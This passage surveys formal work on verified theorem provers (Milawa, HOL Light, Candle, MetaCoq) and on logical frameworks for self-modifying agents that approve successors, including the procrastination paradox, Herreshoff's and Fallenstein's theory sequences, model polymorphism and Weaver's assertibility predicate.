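Their main theorem combines the three results to show that, whatever input Milawa receives when it runs on Jitawa, it will either stop with an error message or announce only true theorems. This covers every use of `switch`. HOL4 can prove that switching is safe because higher-order logic is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound. In effect, a parent with a stronger theory approved a successor with a weaker one. Davis and Myreen found Milawa's induction rule the most interesting case in the soundness proof, because the rule depends on the fact that ordinals cannot decrease forever. Two other researchers had already proved this fact in HOL4, and the soundness of the induction rule followed almost directly.

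A program that always stopped immediately with an error message would also satisfy the theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa through all ten switches on Jitawa, which took five days.

They also list ways the result could still be wrong. HOL4 might have a bug that affected the proof. Their mathematical model of the processor might contain a mistake, or the chip might not behave as the model predicts. Jitawa relies on the operating system and a small unverified program that sets aside memory. The definitions might not even express what the researchers meant by truth in Milawa's logic.

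The project took about four person-years. The proof revealed two minor bugs in a kernel that many careful people had already read, but no way to derive a false theorem. One of the bugs made the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists.

### Can a prover verify itself?

Davis and Myreen had a stronger theory available for judging Milawa's. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, tried to verify a prover in its own logic. HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic with a kernel of only about 400 lines of code. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent HOL from proving Con(HOL), so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

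HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

The first adds an axiom, I, to the theory used for the proof, while the second removes the axiom of infinity, ∞, from the theory being examined.

HOL sorts its objects into types, and a proof of consistency has to find a set to represent each type. There are two basic types, truth values and *individuals*, and for any two types there is also a type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without this axiom, one individual is enough, and every type can be finite. For example, there are two truth values, so there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those 4 to truth values. A single infinite set can contain the sets for all the types, and HOL with the axiom can prove that such a set exists.

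The axiom of infinity requires an infinite set for the type of individuals, such as the set of natural numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values then form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to truth values form a larger one still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough for them all. Axiom I supplies such a set. Ordinary set theory proves that this set exists, so Harrison sees nothing dubious about the axiom, but adding it makes the theory used to verify HOL stronger than HOL itself.

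Harrison argues that the weakened result is still useful because of the bugs that occur in practice. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives have involved renaming variables, and they lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. Suppose a function takes a truth value x and returns a fixed object of another type, also named x. If someone changes the object's type to truth values without renaming it, the two x's become the same, and the function returns its input instead of the fixed object.

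A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced the consistency proofs. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug never seen anywhere else would appear in these proofs. HOL Light can also record its proofs in a form that another prover, Isabelle, can check, and Isabelle is unlikely to have the same bug.

Both proofs concern a detailed model of the kernel, not the code that runs. The model leaves out the rules for introducing new definitions. It also omits some shortcuts, such as checking whether two expressions occupy the same place in memory before rebuilding one of them. Harrison assumed that the compiler, the operating system and the hardware were correct.

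### Candle and MetaCoq

Later work filled in most of the missing layers. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and produced a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical description. They proved that this kernel follows the rules of HOL. Kumar's 2016 dissertation combines a verified kernel with a verified compiler for CakeML. Fallenstein and Kumar used a formal model of HOL to study model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

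Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) completed the chain of verification with *Candle*, a full prover that works much like HOL Light. They proved that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, and their proof extends to the machine code. As with Milawa, users must still trust the processor.

The Candle proof was carried out in HOL4, whose logic is essentially the one Candle implements, so HOL4 cannot prove that this logic is consistent without a further assumption. "Valid" means true under every suitable interpretation, and if there were none, every sentence would be valid, including 0 = 1. To conclude that Candle never exports a contradiction, we must also assume that there are enough sets to interpret the logic. Axiom I provides this assumption in Harrison's proof.

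Candle's developers later added a function for fast computation to its kernel. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023) reports that the function speeds up some proofs by several orders of magnitude. The developers justified the change by extending the soundness proof in HOL4. People outside the system approved the new kernel, whereas Milawa's current checker verifies the proof that justifies its own replacement.

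The MetaCoq project met the same limit in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, where checking a proof amounts to checking the type of a program. Its developers wrote a type checker for Coq's core language in Coq and proved it correct there, assuming that every well-typed program in the core language eventually finishes running. The checker has to run programs to compare types, so they needed this assumption to show that it always reaches an answer. The assumption also implies that the core logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem that logic cannot prove the assumption.

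### A tower with gates

Milawa allows changes to its checker but not to the rule for approving them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which that rule can change too. The system is a *reflective tower*, a stack of interpreters in which each level runs the program below it. A program at level 0 can alter the interpreter running it at level 1, and level 1 can alter level 2 in the same way.

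Earlier languages of this kind put no restrictions on such changes, which made it very hard to prove anything about programs written in them. Amin places a gate between each level and the next. A person, a language model or a search program may propose a change, but must supply evidence that the change meets the gate's policy. In Amin's main example, the evidence is a proof, which the kernel of the proof assistant Lean can check, so the proposer doesn't need to be reliable.

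The policy in this example requires every change to be a *conservative extension*, which means roughly that it may add new behaviour but must preserve what existing programs do. In Lisp, (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2", while (2 3 4) is normally an error because 2 is not a function. One change makes a number act as multiplication by that number, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate admits this change because (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6.

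An extension of an extension is also an extension of the original, so the policy guarantees that the system remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of changes.

A program can change any gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up, so no gate approves changes to its own policy. The guarantee therefore also depends on the higher gate, because a weakened policy below could let through later changes that break old programs. Lean's kernel stays fixed and must be trusted, so moving up the tower does not provide a stronger theory. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

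The policy does not ensure that new behaviour is good. Making (2 3 4) equal to 9 would be just as conservative as making it equal to 24, because the expression had no value before.

### Printing a theorem and acting on it

Milawa shows that someone who already trusts a theory can replace its checker with a far more powerful one without making any new theorems provable, and that the checker in use can verify the argument for the replacement. Jitawa and Candle show that the argument can extend through the compiler to machine code. Certified changes to the top layers of the substrate are therefore possible, but they take a few years of work.

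The fidelity proofs would still hold if the theory were wrong. If Level 1 had an axiom that wrongly placed a petrol depot to the north, all eleven levels would accept this, and every switch would still go through. A soundness proof in HOL4 would fail because it compares the axioms with an account of what is true, but relying on such a proof requires trusting HOL4's stronger theory.

Milawa also has an easier job than an agent. It only reports that a sentence is a theorem, and the report is correct as long as the sentence has a proof. So the kernel only needs to prove the fidelity claim about a new checker. The agent in the register puzzle could prove the fidelity claim for a Level 11 checker too, but its $20 depends on the numbers themselves, so it would still need the soundness schema.

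## Formal systems that let trust pass down an endless line of successors

An agent that lets its successor act on proofs must trust a theory other than its own, and the chain from T+3 down to T allows this for only a few generations. Researchers at MIRI's workshops looked for theories that would let the line of agents continue forever. They found several, but each gives its agents strange beliefs or limits the goals they can pursue.

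### Four tests

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four tests for such a system.

- *Endless tiling.* An agent can approve a successor of its own design, which can approve another, and so on without limit and without a steady loss of strength.
- *Coherent quantified belief.* If an agent can prove that it can prove φ(n) for every n, it can also prove that φ(n) is true for every n. PA fails this test with Goodstein's theorem.
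- *Reflective trust.* An agent approves of acting on its own future conclusions, which the agent that had to lock the registers overnight could not do.
- *Naturalistic trust.* An agent can trust a reliable reasoner anywhere in the world, by the same criterion that it applies to everything else. It makes no difference whether the reasoner is its own future self, a machine it built or a stranger's machine.

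No consistent theory of the usual kind passes the second test in full. As with Artemov's selector proofs, such a theory can prove that, for every derivation, it can prove that the derivation contains no contradiction. The test would then require the theory to prove its own consistency. (The mathematician Nik Weaver and the logician Dan Willard have studied less usual theories, which can prove more about themselves.)

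Löb's theorem similarly rules out complete reflective trust. An agent can at most pass a weaker version of each test, in which it trusts a slightly different theory or trusts its own theory under some condition.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a button is pressed at some point, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

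If the agent trusts its future self completely, it reasons that it can wait, because at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. It then reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

This is the *procrastination paradox*. At every step, the agent's confidence rests on its confidence at the next step, and no agent ever presses the button. A deadline would prevent this. If the button had to be pressed by step 10, the agent at step 10 could not justify waiting, and the earlier agents could rightly rely on it to press the button.

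### Both failures in one model

Fallenstein and Soares show how the paradox and the Löbian obstacle are related, using their agent with a suggester and a verifier. They based the model on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as part of its environment. The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a, which also determines the program that will run afterwards. Let π′ be the new program's policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action from an observation. The expected utility of a is then

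EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The sum runs over the possible next observations o′, each with probability P′(o′). P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between the agent and the world breaks down, for example because something outside interferes with the agent's memory, and EU′∗ is the expected utility in that case. Most older models of agents have no such term because nothing in the modeled environment can affect the agent's internal workings.

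Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakdown, which has a utility of 0.5. Otherwise the agent makes its usual observation, and the new program's default action has a utility of 0.7. If the new program always took its default, the rewrite would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68. The old program's default has an expected utility of 0.6, so the rewrite is an improvement as long as the new program does at least as well as its own default. As before, the agent can prove that it will only by using the soundness schema for the new verifier's theory.

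One option is to give the agent a theory T that contains its own soundness schema. The agent can then approve the rewrite, but it also falls into the paradox. Suppose pressing the button is the default action and has a utility of 1, while waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next. The agent can prove from its own code that its next action will either be the default or have a proof in T that it is worth at least 1. The schema then implies that waiting is worth at least 1, so the verifier accepts it. If the next action is also to wait, the equation for the utility of waiting only sets it equal to itself, so it does not expose the mistake.

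The argument for waiting can also mislead agents whose theories are consistent. T is inconsistent, which makes a bad decision unsurprising, but the argument does not rely on that inconsistency.

The agent could instead use a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which does not prove its own soundness schema. The agent then cannot approve either the harmless rewrite or waiting, so it takes the default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

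### Why the simplest endless sequence is inconsistent

Each agent in the line could instead use a different theory. Let T₀ be T with the soundness schema for T₁ added, let T₁ be T with the schema for T₂ added, and so on without end. The first agent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on. Because the indices increase, they never run out. The diagonal lemma makes these definitions possible, even though they look circular.

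Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. The reason is that every theory in the sequence proves a sentence S:

*From some point on, every theory in the sequence is consistent.*

T₀ proves S as follows. Suppose that T₅ is inconsistent. Then T₄ can prove this by checking the contradiction. But T₄ also proves that T₅ is consistent, so T₄ is inconsistent. By the same argument, T₃, T₂ and T₁ are inconsistent. But T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so it also proves that T₅ is consistent. The same reasoning works for every other theory after T₀, and each later theory can prove the same about those that come after it.

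The theory T + S proves its own consistency, because S implies that some theory Tₘ is consistent, and Tₘ contains T and proves S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + S is therefore inconsistent. T₀ contains T and proves S, so it is inconsistent too, as are the other theories for the same reason.

The argument depends on T being able to prove that *every* theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. It might not apply to a sequence for which this is true but T cannot prove it.

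### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff found such a sequence by attaching a condition to each trust axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory Tₙ is now PA plus the axioms

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x))

for every formula φ. (The subscript on the box now names a theory, not a limit on length.)

If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can confirm each case by calculation. An agent that uses T₅ can check that 5 does not code a contradiction and drop the condition. This leaves the full soundness schema for T₆, so the agent can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can check 6 in the same way and approve one that uses T₇, and so on indefinitely.

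PA can no longer prove the general fact that made the simpler sequence fail. To prove that every theory in the sequence can drop its condition, PA would have to prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n. That statement is the consistency of ZF, which PA cannot prove.

The agents also stay strong. Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so Tₙ proves everything in PA+1. Tₙ₊₁ likewise proves everything in PA+1, so Tₙ also proves everything in PA+2, and so on. Every agent in the line can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, and can prove more than any agent in the sequence PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

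### Why the repaired theories are consistent

If ZF is consistent, so are all of Herreshoff's theories. Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a short argument for the same result about a closely related sequence.

We work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number codes a contradiction. For illustration, we take the smallest to be 4, though a real one would be enormous. PA proves that ψ(4) is false, so the trust axioms of T₄ add nothing to PA. T₃ adds the soundness schema for T₄, which makes it equivalent to PA+1. T₂ is then equivalent to PA+2, T₁ to PA+3 and T₀ to PA+4. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent for every n. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

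This is the same as proving that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. The contradiction could be checked in ZF, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

### What Herreshoff's agents believe

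The price is that every agent in the line believes that ZF is inconsistent. Let A be the statement "every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose for the moment that PA proves A. Each Tₙ then proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent, and it can continue like this:

1. Suppose that ZF is consistent.
2. Then n does not code a contradiction in ZF, so ψ(n) holds.
3. By the trust axiom, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
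4. Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, so ZF is inconsistent.
5. This contradicts line 1, so ZF is inconsistent.

So if PA proves A, then every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is what A states. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □A → A, where □ means provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A.

No agent will ever find the contradiction it expects. Agent 5 knows that 5 is not the code, agent 6 knows that 6 is not, and each expects a later number to be. In effect, the agents believe that trust will fail at some later successor.

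This belief can affect what they do. Suppose one of them wants the button pressed and can build a device that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so its criterion of action allows it to build the device and then do nothing else. If ZF is consistent, the device will search forever and never press the button. *Vingean reflection* likewise reports that Herreshoff's sequence is subject to the procrastination paradox.

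Replacing ψ with a different condition would not help. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any infinite series of theories that extend PA, each of which proves the soundness of the next. All such theories have only *nonstandard models*, which means that any structure in which their axioms are true must contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theories therefore prove something false about the ordinary numbers.

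We can see why by stating the button problem in arithmetic. Suppose agent i presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent will press it. If agent i + 1 presses the button, then an agent after i has pressed it. If agent i + 1 doesn't, Tᵢ₊₁ must prove that an agent after i + 1 will, and since Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, it follows that one will. So Tᵢ proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent i waits. The same is true for every i. Each theory proves that some agent will press the button, but that agent's number is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number.

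### Trusting only some of the successor's conclusions

The paradox concerns a claim that something will *eventually* happen. Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Christiano, avoids it by replacing soundness with consistency. Tₙ is now PA plus a single axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF. An argument like the one above shows that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Every added axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

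If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, that is enough to guarantee the truth of any claim it proves of the form "at every time t, such-and-such holds", provided a calculation can settle each particular t. Logicians call these Π₁ claims. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that a simulated dam never overflows, but the dam does overflow at some time. The calculation up to that time can be carried out as a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the dam overflows, so Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the claim, the claim is true.

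In the register puzzle, the parent lacked only a proof that its successor's theory was consistent. With these theories, agents could pass the puzzle from one successor to the next indefinitely. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which has the right form if a computer could in principle calculate what the world does up to any given time.

"Somebody will press the button" does not have this form. If it is false, no calculation up to a given time will reveal that. The agent therefore cannot use its successor's proof as a reason to wait, and according to *Vingean reflection* this version of the sequence avoids the paradox. But an agent with such an open-ended goal also cannot rely on a successor to achieve it. The goal would need a deadline, because a calculation can settle whether somebody presses the button by noon on Friday.

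Fallenstein and Soares found that this limited trust also works for agents that maximise reward, if later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all the reward still to come is worth at most 1/1,024. If a plan is worse than the default, adding up the rewards for enough steps will show this, even allowing for the largest possible reward at every later step. "This plan is at least as good as the default" is therefore also a claim that a calculation would refute if it were false. The result requires the rewards and weights to be computable fractions and the sum of the weights to be computable.

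The theories in this sequence become slightly weaker, because Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. Fallenstein argues that this loss does not build up. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and here the ordinal never increases from one theory to the next. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, which is why the earlier line of agents had to end. In this sequence, it means that the ordinal must eventually stay constant, and from then on all the agents' theories have the same strength by this measure.

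### One theory for every agent

*Parametric polymorphism*, another of Fallenstein's ideas, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a new constant, κ, to the language of T. The constant stands for some number, but the theory does not specify which. T must be sound, and the new theory, Tκ, is T plus the axioms

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1))

for every formula φ, where □ means provability in Tκ itself. So if κ is not zero, anything that Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1. For a sentence that does not mention κ, the axiom is simply the soundness schema with the condition κ > 0.

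Löb's theorem causes no contradiction here because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", so if it could also prove κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency.

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, as one can show by induction.

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every new axiom is true.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything that Tκ proves is then also true when κ is n, because correct reasoning from true axioms gives true conclusions. Now let κ be n + 1. The new axioms state that whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1, which is n, and this has just been shown.

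For agents, κ is a number of steps. An agent takes an action only after proving in Tκ that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Otherwise it does nothing, which we assume is always safe. To approve a successor that works the same way, the parent considers two cases. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. If κ is greater than 0, the parent first proves that its own step is safe. It then uses the successor's design to prove that the successor will act only if Tκ proves the action safe for κ steps. By the axiom, any such action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the parent's own step, this covers all κ steps.

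### The case of κ = 3

Suppose κ is 3, though none of the agents knows this. The first agent's proof shows that three steps are safe. It relies on its successor finding a proof that κ steps are safe from step 2 onwards. The axiom guarantees only κ − 1 of those steps, which is two. The successor relies on the next agent in the same way, so the guarantee becomes shorter each time.

| Agent | Acts at | Value of κ for which its proof has to hold | Steps that must be safe |
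|---|---|---|---|
| First | step 1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second | step 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Third | step 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | step 4 | 0 | none |

All four agents use the same theory and prove the same sentence, "this action is safe for the next κ steps", so none of them counts down. The fourth agent also proves that its action is safe for the next κ steps, but the first agent's guarantee for κ = 3 does not depend on those steps.

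From outside Tκ, we can see that an action it proves safe for κ steps is safe forever. The axioms of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so its theorems are too, including the theorem that the action is safe for κ steps.

The agents cannot reach this conclusion. They must treat the future as if it ended after an unknown, finite number of steps, possibly none. This makes them cautious in some cases, since an action that would cause a disaster at step 1,000 is not provably safe for κ steps. But it could also make them short-sighted. Suppose an agent must prove that a plan will earn at least as much reward over κ steps as doing nothing. It could not justify giving up ten steps of reward to build a faster processor, however much it would gain afterwards, because κ might be 10. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a rational agent, or why the agent should believe axioms about it.

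*Vingean reflection* reports that parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to prove that somebody will press the button within κ steps. If κ is 0, only pressing it now meets the goal, so the agent cannot prove that waiting is good enough. A safety goal adds no such requirement at κ = 0, because any action keeps the agent safe for zero steps.

### Model polymorphism in higher-order logic

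The idea later became known as *model polymorphism*. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented it in HOL4, the theorem prover in which Davis and Myreen had verified Milawa. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic in which they prove their theorems, from inner HOL, a formal description of that logic within outer HOL. Given a suitable sentence φ, their software proves "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", subject to an extra assumption.

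The first part of the theorem, which Kumar and his colleagues had already proved, is that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. For the second part, the software constructs a model in which the numbers, functions and definitions in φ match those of outer HOL, so that if φ is true in the model, it is also true outside it. Most of the work went into this second part, in which the software proves that the inner and outer versions of each expression in φ have the same meaning, starting with the smallest parts and working upwards.

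The extra assumption is that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable infinity too large to reach from smaller sets, either by forming the set of all subsets of one or by combining fewer than that infinite number of them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had already derived a model of HOL from a model of set theory. The new work derives the model of set theory from this simpler assumption.

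Outer HOL can use the assumption, but inner HOL cannot, so the theorem supports only one round of trust. If inner HOL may assume one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two, one larger than the other. Repeating this gives another finite hierarchy of assumptions. Model polymorphism instead treats the number of cardinals as a variable.

Fallenstein and Kumar imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe design requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, then checks that the part of the code that handles replacements has not changed. Their more flexible design allows that part to change as well. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another.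 The system installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of

∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v))

The software proves that if HOL proves this sentence, then

∀t (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v))

So trusting a proof uses up one cardinal, but the new version also has to be safe for one fewer update. For example, to show that the first version is safe for three updates, we have to show that anything it installs will be safe for two more. The second formula guarantees this if there are three nested cardinals. The proof for the new version can repeat this argument with only two cardinals, because only two updates are left. Every version can therefore use the same logic and the same rule for approving updates.

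To conclude that the first version will be safe for any number of updates, its designers must assume LCA(t) for every t. They can justify this by assuming that a *Mahlo cardinal* exists, which is a much stronger assumption but a familiar one in set theory. The designers therefore still rely on a stronger theory than the system they are judging does.

Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of these trust principles, with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof scripts, but left building an actual self-modifying system for later. They also suggested using the method to build a prover like Milawa. It would require only that whatever a new checker accepts is true, so, unlike in Milawa, a new checker could in principle prove more than the old one.

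### Comparing the constructions

None of these constructions provides full naturalistic trust. In Herreshoff's sequence and Fallenstein's, whether an agent can trust another depends on their places in the line. An agent that uses T₅ can trust one that uses T₆ but not a stranger that also uses T₅, even though the stranger is just as reliable as it is.

Agents that use Tκ aren't arranged in a line, but they have a related problem. When one relies on another agent's proof, its guarantee loses a step. For a parent, this loss is offset because its successor acts one step later. But an agent that relies on a stranger acting at the same time can prove safety for only κ − 1 steps.

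The table applies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four tests to each construction. "Checkable claims" are those that a calculation would refute if they were false.

| Construction | Endless tiling | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite chain from T+n to T | no, it ends | only from proofs in weaker theories | no | only for users of weaker theories |
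| Endless sequence without conditions | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Herreshoff's sequence | yes, but the agents believe that ZF is inconsistent | from proofs in the next theory | only after a switch to the next theory | only for agents further down the line |
| Fallenstein's sequence | yes, for checkable claims | from proofs of checkable claims in the next theory | for checkable claims, after a switch to the next theory | for checkable claims by agents further down the line |
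| Parametric polymorphism | yes, for κ steps | only if κ > 0 | only if κ > 0, with one step fewer | only if κ > 0, with one step fewer |
| Model polymorphism in HOL | yes, with enough large cardinals | with one more cardinal | with one more cardinal | with one more cardinal |

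## Changing the logic of belief or the rule for acting

The endless sequences of theories and the constant κ change what an agent can prove, but the agent still acts only after proving that its goal follows. Designers could instead let it act on weaker grounds than a proof, or give it a logic in which Löb's theorem fails. These changes help an agent use a proof another machine has already found, but they help much less with building a successor and letting it act.

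### A licence to act on provability

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine M that reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S and sends a message when it has proved A. M learns from the message that A is provable (□A), but without the soundness schema it cannot conclude A. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. M can have the same trouble without an assistant if it finds a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

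Both paradoxes disappear if the designers let M act on □A whenever it may act on A. M then no longer needs to infer A from □A.

This makes M more dependent on its theory. Suppose S is PA plus the axiom □⊥. S is consistent, but it proves that every sentence is provable, so with the wider licence M could take any action that some sentence would permit.

Two other paradoxes remain even if S is sound. One involves statements about every n, such as Goodstein's theorem. PA proves ∀n □H(n), which says that each Goodstein sequence provably reaches zero. If M reasons in PA and may act on ∀n H(n), the wider licence also lets it act on □∀n H(n). But PA proves neither ∀n H(n) nor □∀n H(n).

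The other paradox, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, involves "or". Suppose M knows that one of two things happened overnight: a repair crew fitted a strut that makes A true, or an assistant proved A. M can then prove A ∨ □A. Either A or □A alone would permit the action, but M doesn't know which one holds. M also can't assume that A implies □A, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

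If M deleted every "it is provable that" from its theorems and acted on what was left, it could act on a false statement. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### When the number of steps is unknown

A more permissive rule would let an AI act on A, □A, □□A and so on. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post about Weaver's suggestion, describes an AI that watches the display of a theorem prover. If the prover displays only lemmas it has proved in PA, the AI can use them. But if the prover follows the same permissive rule and displays A once it has proved □ⁿA (A with n boxes in front) for some n, the AI knows only that some such n exists, and its rule does not let it act on that. The AI could act if the prover also displayed n.

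Adding a licence for "there is an n such that □ⁿA" leads to the same problem again. A prover that used this licence would display A after proving that such an n exists, and the AI would know only that the existence of such an n is provable, not that one exists.

The post defends the AI's refusal with a parable. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons the same way she does, accepts it. The advisor accepted it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past, so nobody has ever proved the theorem. The number n rules this out. A prover that relies on a display showing A and 1,584 must show at least 1,585, so the number falls with each step back and the chain must end at somebody who proved A. Every prover in this chain can use PA, whereas the chain from T+3 down to T needs a different theory for each agent.

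An infinite past is unrealistic, but according to the post it still matters for a rule meant for real machines, because ordinary mathematics can describe such a chain. If a theory allowed every agent in the chain to trust the one before, that description could be turned into a proof of a contradiction in the theory.

### Assertibility

Weaver proposes a new predicate, written here as Assert(A), which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. Unlike □A, it does not refer to proofs in a particular formal system. Its axioms are as follows.

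- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one of them is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, so is "there is an n such that A(n)".
- If "A implies B" and A are both assertible, so is B.
- *Capture:* A → Assert(A), for every sentence A.

The logic has no axiom Assert(A) → A, which Weaver calls *release*, because adopting it would mean accepting every justification as sound at once, including any that relied on release itself. The logic is also *intuitionistic*, which here means that M may assume "A or not A" for ordinary arithmetic but not when A mentions assertibility.

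A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why both restrictions matter. If L held, it would be assertible by capture and not assertible by its definition, so L is false. With release, L's falsehood would imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, so L would also be true. If M could assume that L is either assertible or not, it could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Without release or this assumption, M can prove that L is false but cannot prove that L is not assertible.

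Weaver adds the predicate to a theory S that extends PA, along with an axiom stating that all the main axioms are assertible. Call the result S′. Its axioms are assertible and its rule of inference preserves assertibility, so by going through any proof line by line, S′ can show that the conclusion is assertible. It therefore proves, as a single statement about all sentences φ,

□φ → Assert(φ)

where □ means provability in S′ itself. Weaver calls this *assertible soundness*. S′ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is Assert(φ) instead of φ, and without release S′ cannot remove the predicate.

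The new rule for acting is that whenever A permits an action, so does Assert(A). This settles all four paradoxes.

| What M has proved | How M reaches a sentence that permits the action |
|---|---|
| □A, from an assistant's message | □A → Assert(A) |
| □A, without writing out the proof of A | □A → Assert(A) |
| ∀n □A(n) | ∀n □A(n) → ∀n Assert(A(n)) → Assert(∀n A(n)) |
| A ∨ □A | both halves imply Assert(A), the first by capture |

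The agent that turned down a certain $20 because PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem could now accept it.

Whether the rule is safe depends on S. Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S′ does not prove A, or that A is assertible, or that it is assertible that A is assertible, and so on. It is not enough for S to be consistent, because if S is PA with the added axiom □⊥, S′ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

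M cannot prove this guarantee for itself. Weaver points out that S′'s axioms about assertibility would all hold if every sentence were assertible, so a consistent S′ cannot prove any sentence, even 0 = 1, to be unassertible. When M acts on Assert(A), it relies on a notion that, as far as M can prove, might apply to every sentence, so the designers have to supply the belief that S is sound.

### From an assistant to a successor

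A parent that builds a successor has to approve conclusions the successor has not reached yet. In the register puzzle, assertible soundness partly solves this problem. The parent proves W(x, y) → □Good(x, y) from the successor's design, and so W(x, y) → Assert(Good(x, y)). For each pair, if the successor will choose x and y, Good(x, y) is assertible. If it won't, W(x, y) → Good(x, y) is trivially true, and so assertible by capture. In both cases W(x, y) → Good(x, y) is assertible, and under the new rule the parent may build the successor.

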